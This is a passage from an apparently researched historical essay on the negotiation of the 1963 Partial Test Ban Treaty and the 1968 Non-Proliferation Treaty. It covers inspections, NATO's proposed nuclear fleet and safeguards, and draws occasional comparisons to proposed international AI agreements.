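Even so, the two sides came fairly close to a deal. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except small underground ones. The Soviet Union accepted, provided that everyone also suspended the small tests while scientists worked on detecting them. The leaders planned to settle the length of that suspension and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

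In the summer of 1961 a confrontation over West Berlin ended the moratorium on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and on 30 October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. Kennedy told a colleague that the Soviets had "spit in our eye three times". He restarted underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet Union's first new test and atmospheric tests the following April.

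These two crises both set back the test ban, so if the missile crisis led to the treaty, we need to explain why a third crisis helped. One possible reason is that the missile crisis brought the leaders closer to nuclear war and then ended clearly, with a compromise, while the Berlin dispute dragged on and gave both governments reasons to show their strength.

### The two drafts of August 1962

By late 1961 the Geneva conference was no longer taken seriously. Time reported that at its 341st session the American delegate insisted on inspections, while the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, offered a four-paragraph treaty without them.

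By the summer of 1962, a research programme called Project Vela had found that fewer Soviet tremors could be mistaken for nuclear tests than American officials had believed, so the United States could reduce the number of inspections it wanted. Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless saw no use in haggling over the number while the Soviets were refusing all inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's official history. Kennedy's advisers began to consider a ban on atmospheric tests as a fallback.

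On 27 August the Americans and British presented two complete draft treaties in Geneva. The first banned all tests and left the number of inspections open. The second banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. In Kennedy's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (1962), the two leaders said they strongly preferred the first but would sign the second, which governments could verify "without on-site inspections".

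The Soviet Union quickly rejected both drafts. It objected to foreign inspectors and control posts, but that explains only its rejection of the first draft. It had refused an atmospheric ban in 1959, saying it wanted to stop all tests, and it probably disliked the second draft for the same reason. In November 1961 it had proposed a ban in the same three environments, but with an indefinite, uninspected halt to underground tests.

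The United States also had people whose job was to work on such drafts, at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had created in 1961. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby draws on his experience as a staff member there to argue that a small agency with a mix of experts and direct access to the President could do work that other departments couldn't.

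### October 1962 and the leaders' letters

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and said he was prepared to use force. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

Kennedy and Khrushchev turned to arms control on the day they settled the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their letters of 28 October quotes Khrushchev as wanting to continue discussing general disarmament and a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger", and named a test ban as one of his priorities.

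On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He was willing to accept two or three inspections a year. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that perhaps only the people responsible for these weapons fully understood the devastation they would cause.

The letters are good evidence that the crisis frightened both men and made a test ban more urgent to them, but weaker evidence that it changed what either would accept. Khrushchev was returning to an old position, since the Soviet Union had already offered three inspections in July 1960 and withdrawn the offer in 1961. A history of the American arms control agency from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) describes the offer as "a political concession". On 7 January, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he still considered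 inspections unnecessary and had agreed to them only to get a treaty.

### Three inspections or eight

Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, because he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and an American who was present supported him. This was an awkward start, because Khrushchev had made what he saw as a serious concession and Kennedy replied that it was too small.

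| Date | Inspections a year: US and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| 15 July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

The original American figure came from a plan to inspect one in five of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, or about 20 out of 100. If five of 100 tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random, 20 inspections would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one test. Three inspections would have about a one-in-seven chance.

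Better instruments reduce the number of inspections needed. If they could identify 60 of the 100 tremors as earthquakes, eight inspections would cover one in five of the remaining 40, the same share as before. The Americans could therefore demand fewer inspections after Project Vela without accepting more risk. The Soviets used the same findings to argue that inspectors were unnecessary.

Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five inspections a year, so by January 1963 the two sides were actually only two or three apart. Closing that gap might not have produced an agreement, because they also disagreed about how inspections would work and where to put "black boxes", sealed automatic stations that would record tremors. Khrushchev offered three sites, but Kennedy pointed out that all of them were outside the main earthquake zones.

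Khrushchev's deeper objection was to having any foreign inspectors in the country. In March he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection and that Western scientists wanted to bring in spies. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". As in 1946, the weaker side was protecting itself partly by keeping the stronger side ignorant. His suspicion of spying had some basis, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

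By April, nearly six months after the crisis, the talks had stalled again. Senators from both parties thought the American terms were too soft, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep testing. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one, even if verification was imperfect.

### The hotline and a speech

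Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev in April to suggest that senior envoys meet him in Moscow. Meanwhile Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who had met Khrushchev privately, was trying to get Kennedy and Khrushchev past their argument over inspections. Kennedy used some of Cousins's language in his speech at American University in Washington on 10 June.

In a speech, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union, announced the Moscow talks, and said the United States would not resume atmospheric tests unless another country did. PBS reports that the speech had been developing since the missile crisis and that his White House staff wrote it quickly to keep the State Department and the Pentagon from slowing it down. Khrushchev later told the American envoy that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial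 Note* on the speech.

On 20 June the two governments also agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". During the missile crisis, messages between the leaders sometimes took hours to arrive, while ships and aircraft were moving. The crisis contributed more to the hotline than to the test ban, because the hotline fixed a problem that the crisis had made obvious. The hotline was also much easier to agree on, because it didn't limit any weapon or require any inspection, and neither side lost anything by answering the other's messages. The AI hotlines that Dave Friedman proposes as a first step would have the same advantages.

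On 2 July Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

### Ten days in Moscow

The American envoy, Averell Harriman, had negotiated with Stalin during the war. He and Lord Hailsham, the British envoy, met Khrushchev in the Kremlin for three hours and 20 minutes on the afternoon of 15 July. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* describes the meeting.

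Khrushchev said at once that he would not accept a single inspection, not even the two or three he had offered before. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no plans to spy, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and not the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. He was ready to sign a ban that didn't need inspections, though, and the envoys agreed to discuss one.

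Each side then handed over a draft. Harriman's was the partial treaty of August 1962, which he had insisted on bringing although Hailsham had raised questions about it in London. Three days later, in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher reported on the drafting by going through the preamble and six articles of the August text. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, the Soviets accepted this draft with two exceptions.

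The two exceptions were a clause on withdrawal and one that would have allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, if the parties agreed. On 17 July the United States gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for the one on withdrawal, but the two sides then argued for days about the wording. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that Washington thought one Soviet version would let a country cancel the treaty for any reason on 90 days' notice. The two sides settled on language that let a party leave, with three months' notice, if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its supreme interests.

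Two other disputes could have delayed the treaty. The Soviet draft mentioned France, which was testing its own weapons and had sent nobody to Moscow. Khrushchev dropped the reference on the first day. The Soviets also gave up their demand to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact, and the governments mentioned the pact only in the accompanying communiqué.

The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August. Harriman had reminded the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that Kennedy needed 67 votes in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs, whose opposition would have been the most dangerous, agreed to support the treaty once the White House promised to continue underground testing and improve its monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature. The Non-Proliferation Treaty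 later took 20 months to go from signature to entry into force.

### A treaty that governments could check from home

Leaving out underground tests ended the inspection dispute because explosions in the atmosphere are hard to hide. Instruments can detect their sound waves and electromagnetic signals from far away, and aircraft can collect the radioactive particles that drift across borders. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately. Each government could therefore verify the ban with equipment it already had.

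The negotiators made the treaty narrow enough that they no longer had to agree on a number of inspections between three and eight, or persuade Khrushchev that inspectors weren't spies. An AI agreement could likewise start with something visible from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, and leave hidden research for later. The treaties in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* instead try to cover nearly every advanced chip, which is why they need such elaborate checking.

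The ban also avoided the Baruch Plan's problem of who had to act first. All three countries accepted the same duty at the same time, and none had to surrender a bomb or reveal the location of a factory. If one cheated, the others could start testing again. The United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and Pacific test facilities ready for this until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

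This simplicity allowed the arms race to continue through underground testing. McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep developing weapons without worrying about Soviet cheating, and both countries did keep developing them. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

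Some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive gases and particles that crossed borders, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2013). Still, though the treaty was only a small success for arms control, it was a great one for public health because it ended the two superpowers' atmospheric tests, which had caused most of the fallout.

### Why Khrushchev accepted in 1963

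The United States had offered some form of atmospheric test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. The main question is therefore why he accepted a treaty in July 1963 that he had rejected in August 1962.

The letters between Khrushchev and Kennedy suggest that the missile crisis made Khrushchev more interested in a deal, but he went on rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963. If fear had been enough, he could have accepted the August 1962 draft in November. It is more plausible that the crisis persuaded both leaders to try for the full treaty they said they wanted, and that when this failed, they still wanted an agreement enough to accept a smaller one.

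The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing better. While Harriman was in Moscow, Chinese and Soviet officials were holding bitter talks of their own. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks quotes an 18 July cable in which Harriman said he was starting to think Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would stand alone in refusing. At a reception, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help call China to account when it tested its first bomb.

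But Harriman was guessing at another government's motives, and some of the evidence conflicts with his guess. When he sounded out Khrushchev about helping to stop the Chinese nuclear programme, Khrushchev showed no interest and said the bomb would make China more restrained. Khrushchev may have wanted to embarrass China more than to disarm it. Kennedy's motives are also disputed. He certainly hoped a test ban would put pressure on China, but Wang (2020) challenges the common view that he pursued the treaty to drive the two Communist powers apart.

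Public fear of fallout helps explain why both governments kept returning to a test ban after every failure, and why a ban that left out underground tests was still worth having. Kennedy was so concerned about public opinion in 1962 that he asked whether anyone could photograph the mushroom cloud from a test in Nevada. Khrushchev told Harriman that a partial ban would only satisfy the public that nobody was contaminating the atmosphere any more, but that this would be a big thing. Fear of fallout can't explain why the treaty came in 1963, however, because it had been strong since the mid-1950s.

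Better detection played a limited part in the treaty. Project Vela improved the detection of underground tests, which the treaty didn't cover, and Kennedy and Macmillan had already said in September 1961 that existing instruments could monitor an atmospheric ban. But the new data did lead American officials to rewrite their proposals in the summer of 1962, and that work produced the draft treaty for a partial ban.

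Another, less noble reason for the treaty was that the two superpowers had already tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev told Harriman that both sides had done enough. He had less to lose by giving up atmospheric tests in 1963 than he would have had a year earlier.

The crisis and the quarrel with China happened too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed. Both, however, came after most of the preparation. How fast the treaty looks depends on where the count starts:

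| Clock starts at | Time to signature (5 August 1963) |
|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, February 1954 | 9 years 5 months |
| Formal talks in Geneva, October 1958 | 4 years 9 months |
| Draft partial treaty, August 1962 | 11 months |
| End of the missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months |
| Moscow talks, July 1963 | 3 weeks |

The ten days of final talks depended on about nine years of preparation. By October 1962 the governments had a joint scientific report, experienced negotiators, working detection equipment and a complete draft treaty. They also knew from years of failed talks which clauses the other side would never accept. Without this preparation, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have agreed on little more than a hotline, even though the crisis had frightened them.

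Plan A argues for having a plan ready before a crisis, and this supports that argument. The plan that helped here, the August draft, was short and required only existing equipment, and the Soviet government had already seen it. A plan that its future parties have never discussed would leave much more to do after the crisis.

The treaty failed to achieve one of Kennedy's main aims, which was to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

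## The Non-Proliferation Treaty

When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, governments had been discussing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for six years. Ireland had proposed one in 1958, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed it unanimously in 1961, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had yet published a draft. Both disliked the spread of nuclear weapons, but for years each cared more about its own alliance.

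### Atoms for Peace

After the Baruch Plan failed, the great powers gave up on international ownership of atomic industry. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller programme to the UN, later known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for power stations, medicine and farming. Countries that received help would promise not to use it for weapons, and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

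Delegates from 12 countries met in Washington in February 1956 to negotiate the agency's statute. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich describes the American preparations in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted the United States to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. Diplomats did not yet use the word "proliferation" for the spread of nuclear weapons. Apart from one warning about the proliferation of paper, the word does not appear in the hundreds of pages of records from that year's conference on the statute.

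The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Its safeguards covered only the reactors and materials that governments had agreed to place under them, so a country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors.

Atoms for Peace probably helped more countries get closer to a bomb, because it spread reactors, training and research. Roehrlich notes that President Johnson's officials left the programme out when they later claimed that every administration since 1945 had tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the programme also created an inspectorate, which had about ten years of experience by the time anyone needed it for a treaty.

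### The Irish resolution

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in October 1958, but withdrew his proposal for lack of support. Ireland tried again the next year with more success, which may be why the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) dates the Irish initiative to 1959. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or share the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. These two commitments became the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

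The unanimous vote committed governments to little, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and the word "control" left room for the United States to keep its weapons on allied territory.

In April 1963 American officials gave the Soviet Union a draft treaty of three articles. They explained in an accompanying paper that NATO could still create a shared nuclear force, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, rejected the idea at once. Disagreement over the force delayed the treaty for more than three years.

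### A nuclear fleet for NATO

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Americans kept custody of the warheads, while allied forces trained to fire some of them if the US President authorized their use in a war. West Germany wanted more say over weapons that might explode on its own soil, and both Washington and Moscow worried that West Germany might build a bomb.

The United States responded by proposing the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, traces the plan from 1960, when it first appeared. Kennedy settled on surface ships in 1963. West Germans would help run the fleet, but it could not fire without American consent. American officials thought this would satisfy West Germany and so help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

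Soviet officials thought it would do the opposite. Dobrynin predicted that the West Germans would first get the fleet's members to replace unanimous decisions with majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

In October 1963 Khrushchev told his allies that he would tolerate NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty constrained West Germany. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, objected fiercely, and East Germany wanted at least a public campaign against the fleet. A few weeks later Gromyko told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would sign a non-proliferation treaty if the United States dropped the fleet. The two governments eventually made a similar bargain, but it took them three more years.

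The fleet was not popular in the West either. France opposed it, and Britain proposed a different force that would include its own submarines and bombers. The West German politician Franz-Josef Strauss joked that the British proposal, a fleet nobody had created, had torpedoed another that had never sailed. In December 1964 Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree. He leaked his own secret instructions to a newspaper so that both the Soviets and the fleet's supporters in the State Department would know about the change, but some of those supporters kept promoting it.

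### China's bomb and the Gilpatric report

American officials had known a Chinese test was coming and had discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities. By mid-September 1964 they had provisionally ruled this out, according to a record released by the National Security Archive. After the test, Johnson asked a group of outside advisers under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, how to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

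The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, usually called the Gilpatric committee, warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It thought India or Japan might decide within months to build bombs. If either did, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might follow, and it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany to hold back.

Its members started out divided but agreed unanimously that the United States should try much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted Soviet help in getting a treaty as soon as possible, without waiting for NATO to settle the argument over its fleet. They also thought other countries would not forgo the bomb indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race, so they recommended a freeze on missiles and bombers, with cuts of perhaps 30%.

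Several members thought something like the fleet might be essential to keep West Germany from building a bomb, while others thought regular consultation would be enough. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1965) notes that the report left open whether a treaty should permit such a force.

The committee met Johnson on 21 January 1965. In *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, Johnson (1965) thanked them for their "patient and searching counsel". But the administration decided against any public discussion of the report, according to the Office of the Historian. The report had limited immediate influence, and the draft treaty that the United States published seven months later still left room for the fleet.

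### Two drafts that could not both be right

The American draft of 17 August 1965 would have stopped nuclear states from passing weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. It allowed NATO's proposed nuclear fleet because the fleet would have been under joint control with an American veto. The Soviet draft of 24 September ruled the fleet out by banning even a right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons.

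Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council noticed that the Soviet wording might also outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. He thought this could be useful, because Moscow might drop its objection to them if Washington gave up the fleet.

In November 1965 the UN General Assembly voted 93 to 0 for a treaty without "loop-holes". Both superpowers then cited the phrase against each other. The Soviet Union saw the proposed NATO nuclear fleet as the obvious loophole, but the United States held that its existing plans were consistent with the resolution.

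Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had found another way to give West Germany influence. He proposed a committee in which allies would help plan how NATO might use nuclear weapons, without owning any. American officials called this "software", as opposed to the "hardware" of ships and missiles. Under this plan, the Soviet Union would not face German sailors handling nuclear missiles.

### A week in New York

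According to a declassified American memo from the National Security Archive, progress began with talks in Geneva in August 1966, when Washington started to give up on a nuclear force shared by NATO allies. On 22 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested to Gromyko that the two countries draft the treaty's first two articles together. The next day, the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of trying to leave loopholes for West Germany. Rusk complained bluntly about the accusation, but the talks continued.

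A small group of American and Soviet negotiators worked on the wording for about a week at the Waldorf Astoria. The Soviets dropped their language about participation, training and the placing of weapons on allied territory. In return, the Americans accepted a ban on transferring weapons to any recipient, including a group of states, which ended the plan for the fleet. At about the same time, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told Johnson in Washington that nobody still expected a hardware solution.

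When Johnson saw the text in October, he reportedly put the chance that the Soviets would accept it at less than one in a hundred. By December the two sides had agreed on nearly everything except safeguards.

The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving things out. The text covered warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them, and it did not mention consultation within alliances. The negotiators also understood that the treaty would no longer apply once a general war began. In April 1967 the United States gave the Soviet delegation a list of its allies' questions, with answers explaining that existing NATO arrangements could continue. The Soviets did not comment, which was what Washington wanted. If Moscow had contradicted the answers in public, opponents of the treaty in West Germany and Italy would have had a good reason to reject it.

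This worked for nearly fifty years. In 2015, Russia accused NATO of breaking the treaty, and PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) reports that governments increasingly discuss nuclear sharing at meetings that review the treaty. Alberque, who worked for NATO when he wrote his study, argues that the negotiating record plainly supports NATO. The record does support him on what the two governments understood in 1966, but because that understanding depended on one side's silence, it was easier to disown than a written clause would have been.

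### Who would inspect western Europe

On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts with Article III, on safeguards, left blank. Six western European countries already had their own inspectors through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and saw no need for the IAEA's. Every member of Euratom was also in NATO, so the Soviet Union saw this as American allies inspecting themselves.

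In early November the United States proposed that countries could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other countries". Euratom could then keep its inspectors, while the IAEA would satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material. Soviet diplomats complained that this was an ultimatum, and that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had to decide what was really a technical question. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in January 1968.

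Rusk had told the Soviets in 1965 that the United States needed verification more than they did. He reckoned that Moscow got 97% of what it wanted to know from America's open society, another 2% from officials who couldn't keep quiet, and the rest from spies. But the treaty that the two governments wrote required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, which had damaged the talks in 1946 and 1963, didn't matter.

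### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Five of the treaty's articles contain most of the bargain.

| Article | What it requires | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear states must not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or help non-nuclear states to make them | The superpowers, since neither would arm the other's neighbours |
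| II | Non-nuclear states must not receive or make nuclear weapons | The nuclear states, and neighbours of countries that might have built a bomb |
| III | Non-nuclear states must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | Countries worried about a neighbour's secret programme |
| IV | Every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology should help others | Non-nuclear states, especially those that wanted reactors |
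| VI | Every party must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and disarm | Non-nuclear states, if the nuclear states acted on it |

The superpowers' draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico got them to add a separate article on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline and names no weapon. In May 1968 Mexico also asked for negotiations to stop the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. The State Department thought this impractical because checking compliance would mean "standing guard over every weapon". The Soviet arsenal kept growing for almost two decades after the signing.

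Kokotajlo's comparison of *AI 2040: Plan A* with nuclear non-proliferation holds only partly. The United States gave up a proposed fleet and the option of giving its allies nuclear weapons, but it accepted no limit on its own weapons. The treaty is a better precedent for two rivals jointly restraining other countries than for restraining each other, and Plan A would need both kinds of restraint.

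### Why countries without the bomb agreed

Most countries had no prospect of building a nuclear weapon, so they gave up little by signing the treaty, and it made their neighbours less likely to build one. The choice was harder for a country that could build one. It might have preferred that nobody in its region had the bomb, but still have built one if it expected a rival to do so. A treaty with inspections could reassure both countries enough that neither would start.

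The same reasoning could keep countries out of the treaty. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Rusk expected a delay by Brazil to delay Argentina and Chile too, and he and a Soviet ambassador agreed that this was a kind of chain reaction.

American allies also had security guarantees in their defence treaties with the United States, which Johnson reaffirmed on the day of the signing. West Germany already had a permanent seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group. Countries outside the alliances got only general assurances of help from the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a promise never to use nuclear weapons against states that had given them up, because the Soviets wanted to be free to strike West Germany while American weapons were there.

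Non-nuclear states won some changes to the terms too. The United States had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany helped get the initial term cut to 25 years. The parties could also meet every five years to review how the treaty was working, and any of them could withdraw on three months' notice, as under the test ban treaty. When a West German minister raised more problems in July 1968, Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty.

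Some countries also came under pressure. Canada warned India that refusing to sign might endanger Canadian aid and nuclear cooperation. The Soviet Union told Japan that a Japanese bomb would be a serious security concern. India still refused, while Japan said it intended to sign and was only deciding when.

### What safeguards left uncovered

Safeguards under Article III are based on what a non-nuclear state declares, so they can reveal whether someone has taken plutonium from a declared store. They were much less useful for detecting a plant the state had never declared. Inspectors did not get wider access at short notice until the late 1990s, under a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which applies only to countries that accept it.

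A country could also get very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. In May 1968 Richard Rosecrance, a political scientist working for the State Department, called this "nuclear pregnancy". A government could stockpile material suitable for bombs, practise the type of explosion needed using conventional explosives, and develop nuclear engines for warships. It could then legally withdraw from the treaty and quickly assemble a weapon. Rosecrance saw few ways to stop this, and thought the best protection was to keep American forces abroad so that allies did not feel they needed a bomb.

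The treaty did not ban these activities because many of them also have civilian uses. That overlap had led the consultants behind the Baruch Plan to propose international ownership, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries own their enrichment plants and relied on inspectors to notice any misuse in time.

### Did the superpowers collude?

Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed their monopoly on everyone else. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that it needed both bargaining and coercion. The superpowers had to coerce some countries, which was practical only because most of the others complied willingly.

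An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 15 countries could build a bomb, that stopping a determined one takes the superpowers 10 units of effort, and that keeping all 15 from the bomb is worth 60 units to them. If all 15 were determined, stopping them would take 150 units, far more than it is worth. If 12 would hold back willingly as long as the other three did, the superpowers would need to stop only those three, which would take 30 units and be worthwhile.

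The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States threatened to cut off an ally for building a bomb, the ally might turn to the Soviet Union for help, so the threat was much stronger if Moscow would refuse. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding privately and at other countries' expense.

In their view, the superpowers could have promoted a non-proliferation treaty as early as the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in helping certain allies with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union assisted China's weapons programme until 1959, and the United States shared weapon designs with Britain. Then France and China got nuclear weapons and became much more difficult allies, which changed leaders' minds in both Washington and Moscow.

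The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald, doubts this explanation. He thinks the Soviet Union worried far more about Germany than about China. He also gives more weight to the superpowers' approach to nuclear parity. As Soviet missiles became able to destroy American cities, sharing nuclear weapons with allies became more dangerous for the United States. Both superpowers therefore wanted to stabilise Europe, and non-proliferation was partly a result of that.

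Soviet behaviour gives Nuti some support. A Soviet diplomat said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974, West Germany had already signed the treaty, and Moscow did not criticise the test. But American analysts concluded in January 1968 that Soviet interest had broadened beyond Germany, probably because of the Chinese tests and the 1967 war in the Middle East. The two explanations are compatible, since Germany may have brought the Soviet Union into the negotiations and wider worries may have made it want to finish them.

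Joint enforcement was selective. The United States tried to stop Israel and Pakistan from building bombs but did not break with either when those efforts failed. American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons, but beyond the original five, only Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea are known or believed to have done so. South Africa later gave its weapons up. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty and its enforcement with much of this restraint. Others, including the political scientist Etel Solingen, think domestic politics may have mattered more.

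If the treaty depends on cooperation between the great powers, it should weaken when they stop cooperating. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition between the United States, Russia and China is now weakening the treaty.

### The countries that objected

The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to get them. Indian officials said they would not give up their hard-won independence by signing. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told a Canadian envoy that she had to keep the option of a bomb because of the threats from China and Pakistan. Brazilians called the treaty an affront to their sovereignty, and some Italian officials feared permanent "second-class" status. Japan pointed out that only countries without the bomb had to accept inspections.

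These objections were partly about principle and partly about keeping options open. India and Brazil wanted the right to make "peaceful" nuclear explosives for engineering projects, and India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, didn't want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years when nobody could predict what would happen in the region. Israel's ambassador told American officials that it would be a mistake to assure Arab countries that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat.

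Even so, 95 countries voted for the treaty in the General Assembly on 12 June 1968, and more than 50 joined the three sponsors in signing it on 1 July. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 15 in March 1969, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. West Germany and Italy signed in 1969 but did not ratify until 1975. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile also joined in the 1990s. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

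### Where the 23 years went

The time between Hiroshima and the signing divides roughly into three periods.

| Period | Length | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 to April 1963 | 17 years 8 months | No serious negotiation between the superpowers on a treaty of this kind |
| April 1963 to September 1966 | 3 years 5 months | Deadlock over nuclear sharing in NATO |
| September 1966 to July 1968 | 1 year 9 months | Joint drafting, then bargaining with other countries |

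More than three-quarters of the delay came before the United States showed the Soviet Union its first short draft. In those years diplomats argued over the Baruch Plan, founded the IAEA and debated Ireland's proposal, but the two governments that could have made a treaty like this one work were not negotiating it. If Coe and Vaynman are right, both governments could have started negotiating in the 1950s but chose not to.

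During the deadlock, governments exchanged many drafts and letters, but they could not agree while the United States still wanted a shared NATO nuclear fleet. Once it gave up the plan, the negotiators wrote the disputed articles in about a week.

The drafting period could start a few months later, since the National Security Archive says serious drafting did not begin until 1967. With either start date, negotiators spent most of the period on safeguards. The two superpowers had settled nearly everything else by December 1966, but needed another 13 months to agree on who would inspect western Europe.

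## Later arms agreements, fast and slow

In 1966, while American and Soviet negotiators were deadlocked over NATO's nuclear fleet in the non-proliferation talks, their governments took about seven months to write the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit. The two governments distrusted each other just as much in both sets of talks, so distrust alone can't explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty took so long. The concessions each treaty required seem to have mattered more.

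Six later agreements took between eight days and six years, counted from the first formal talks to signature. The presidential initiatives of 1991 involved no talks, so their figure is the time between the two presidents' announcements.

| Agreement | Start to signature | What it limited | Checking | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 to January 1967 (7 months) | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, military bases on the Moon | Tracking from Earth, visits to Moon bases | In force |
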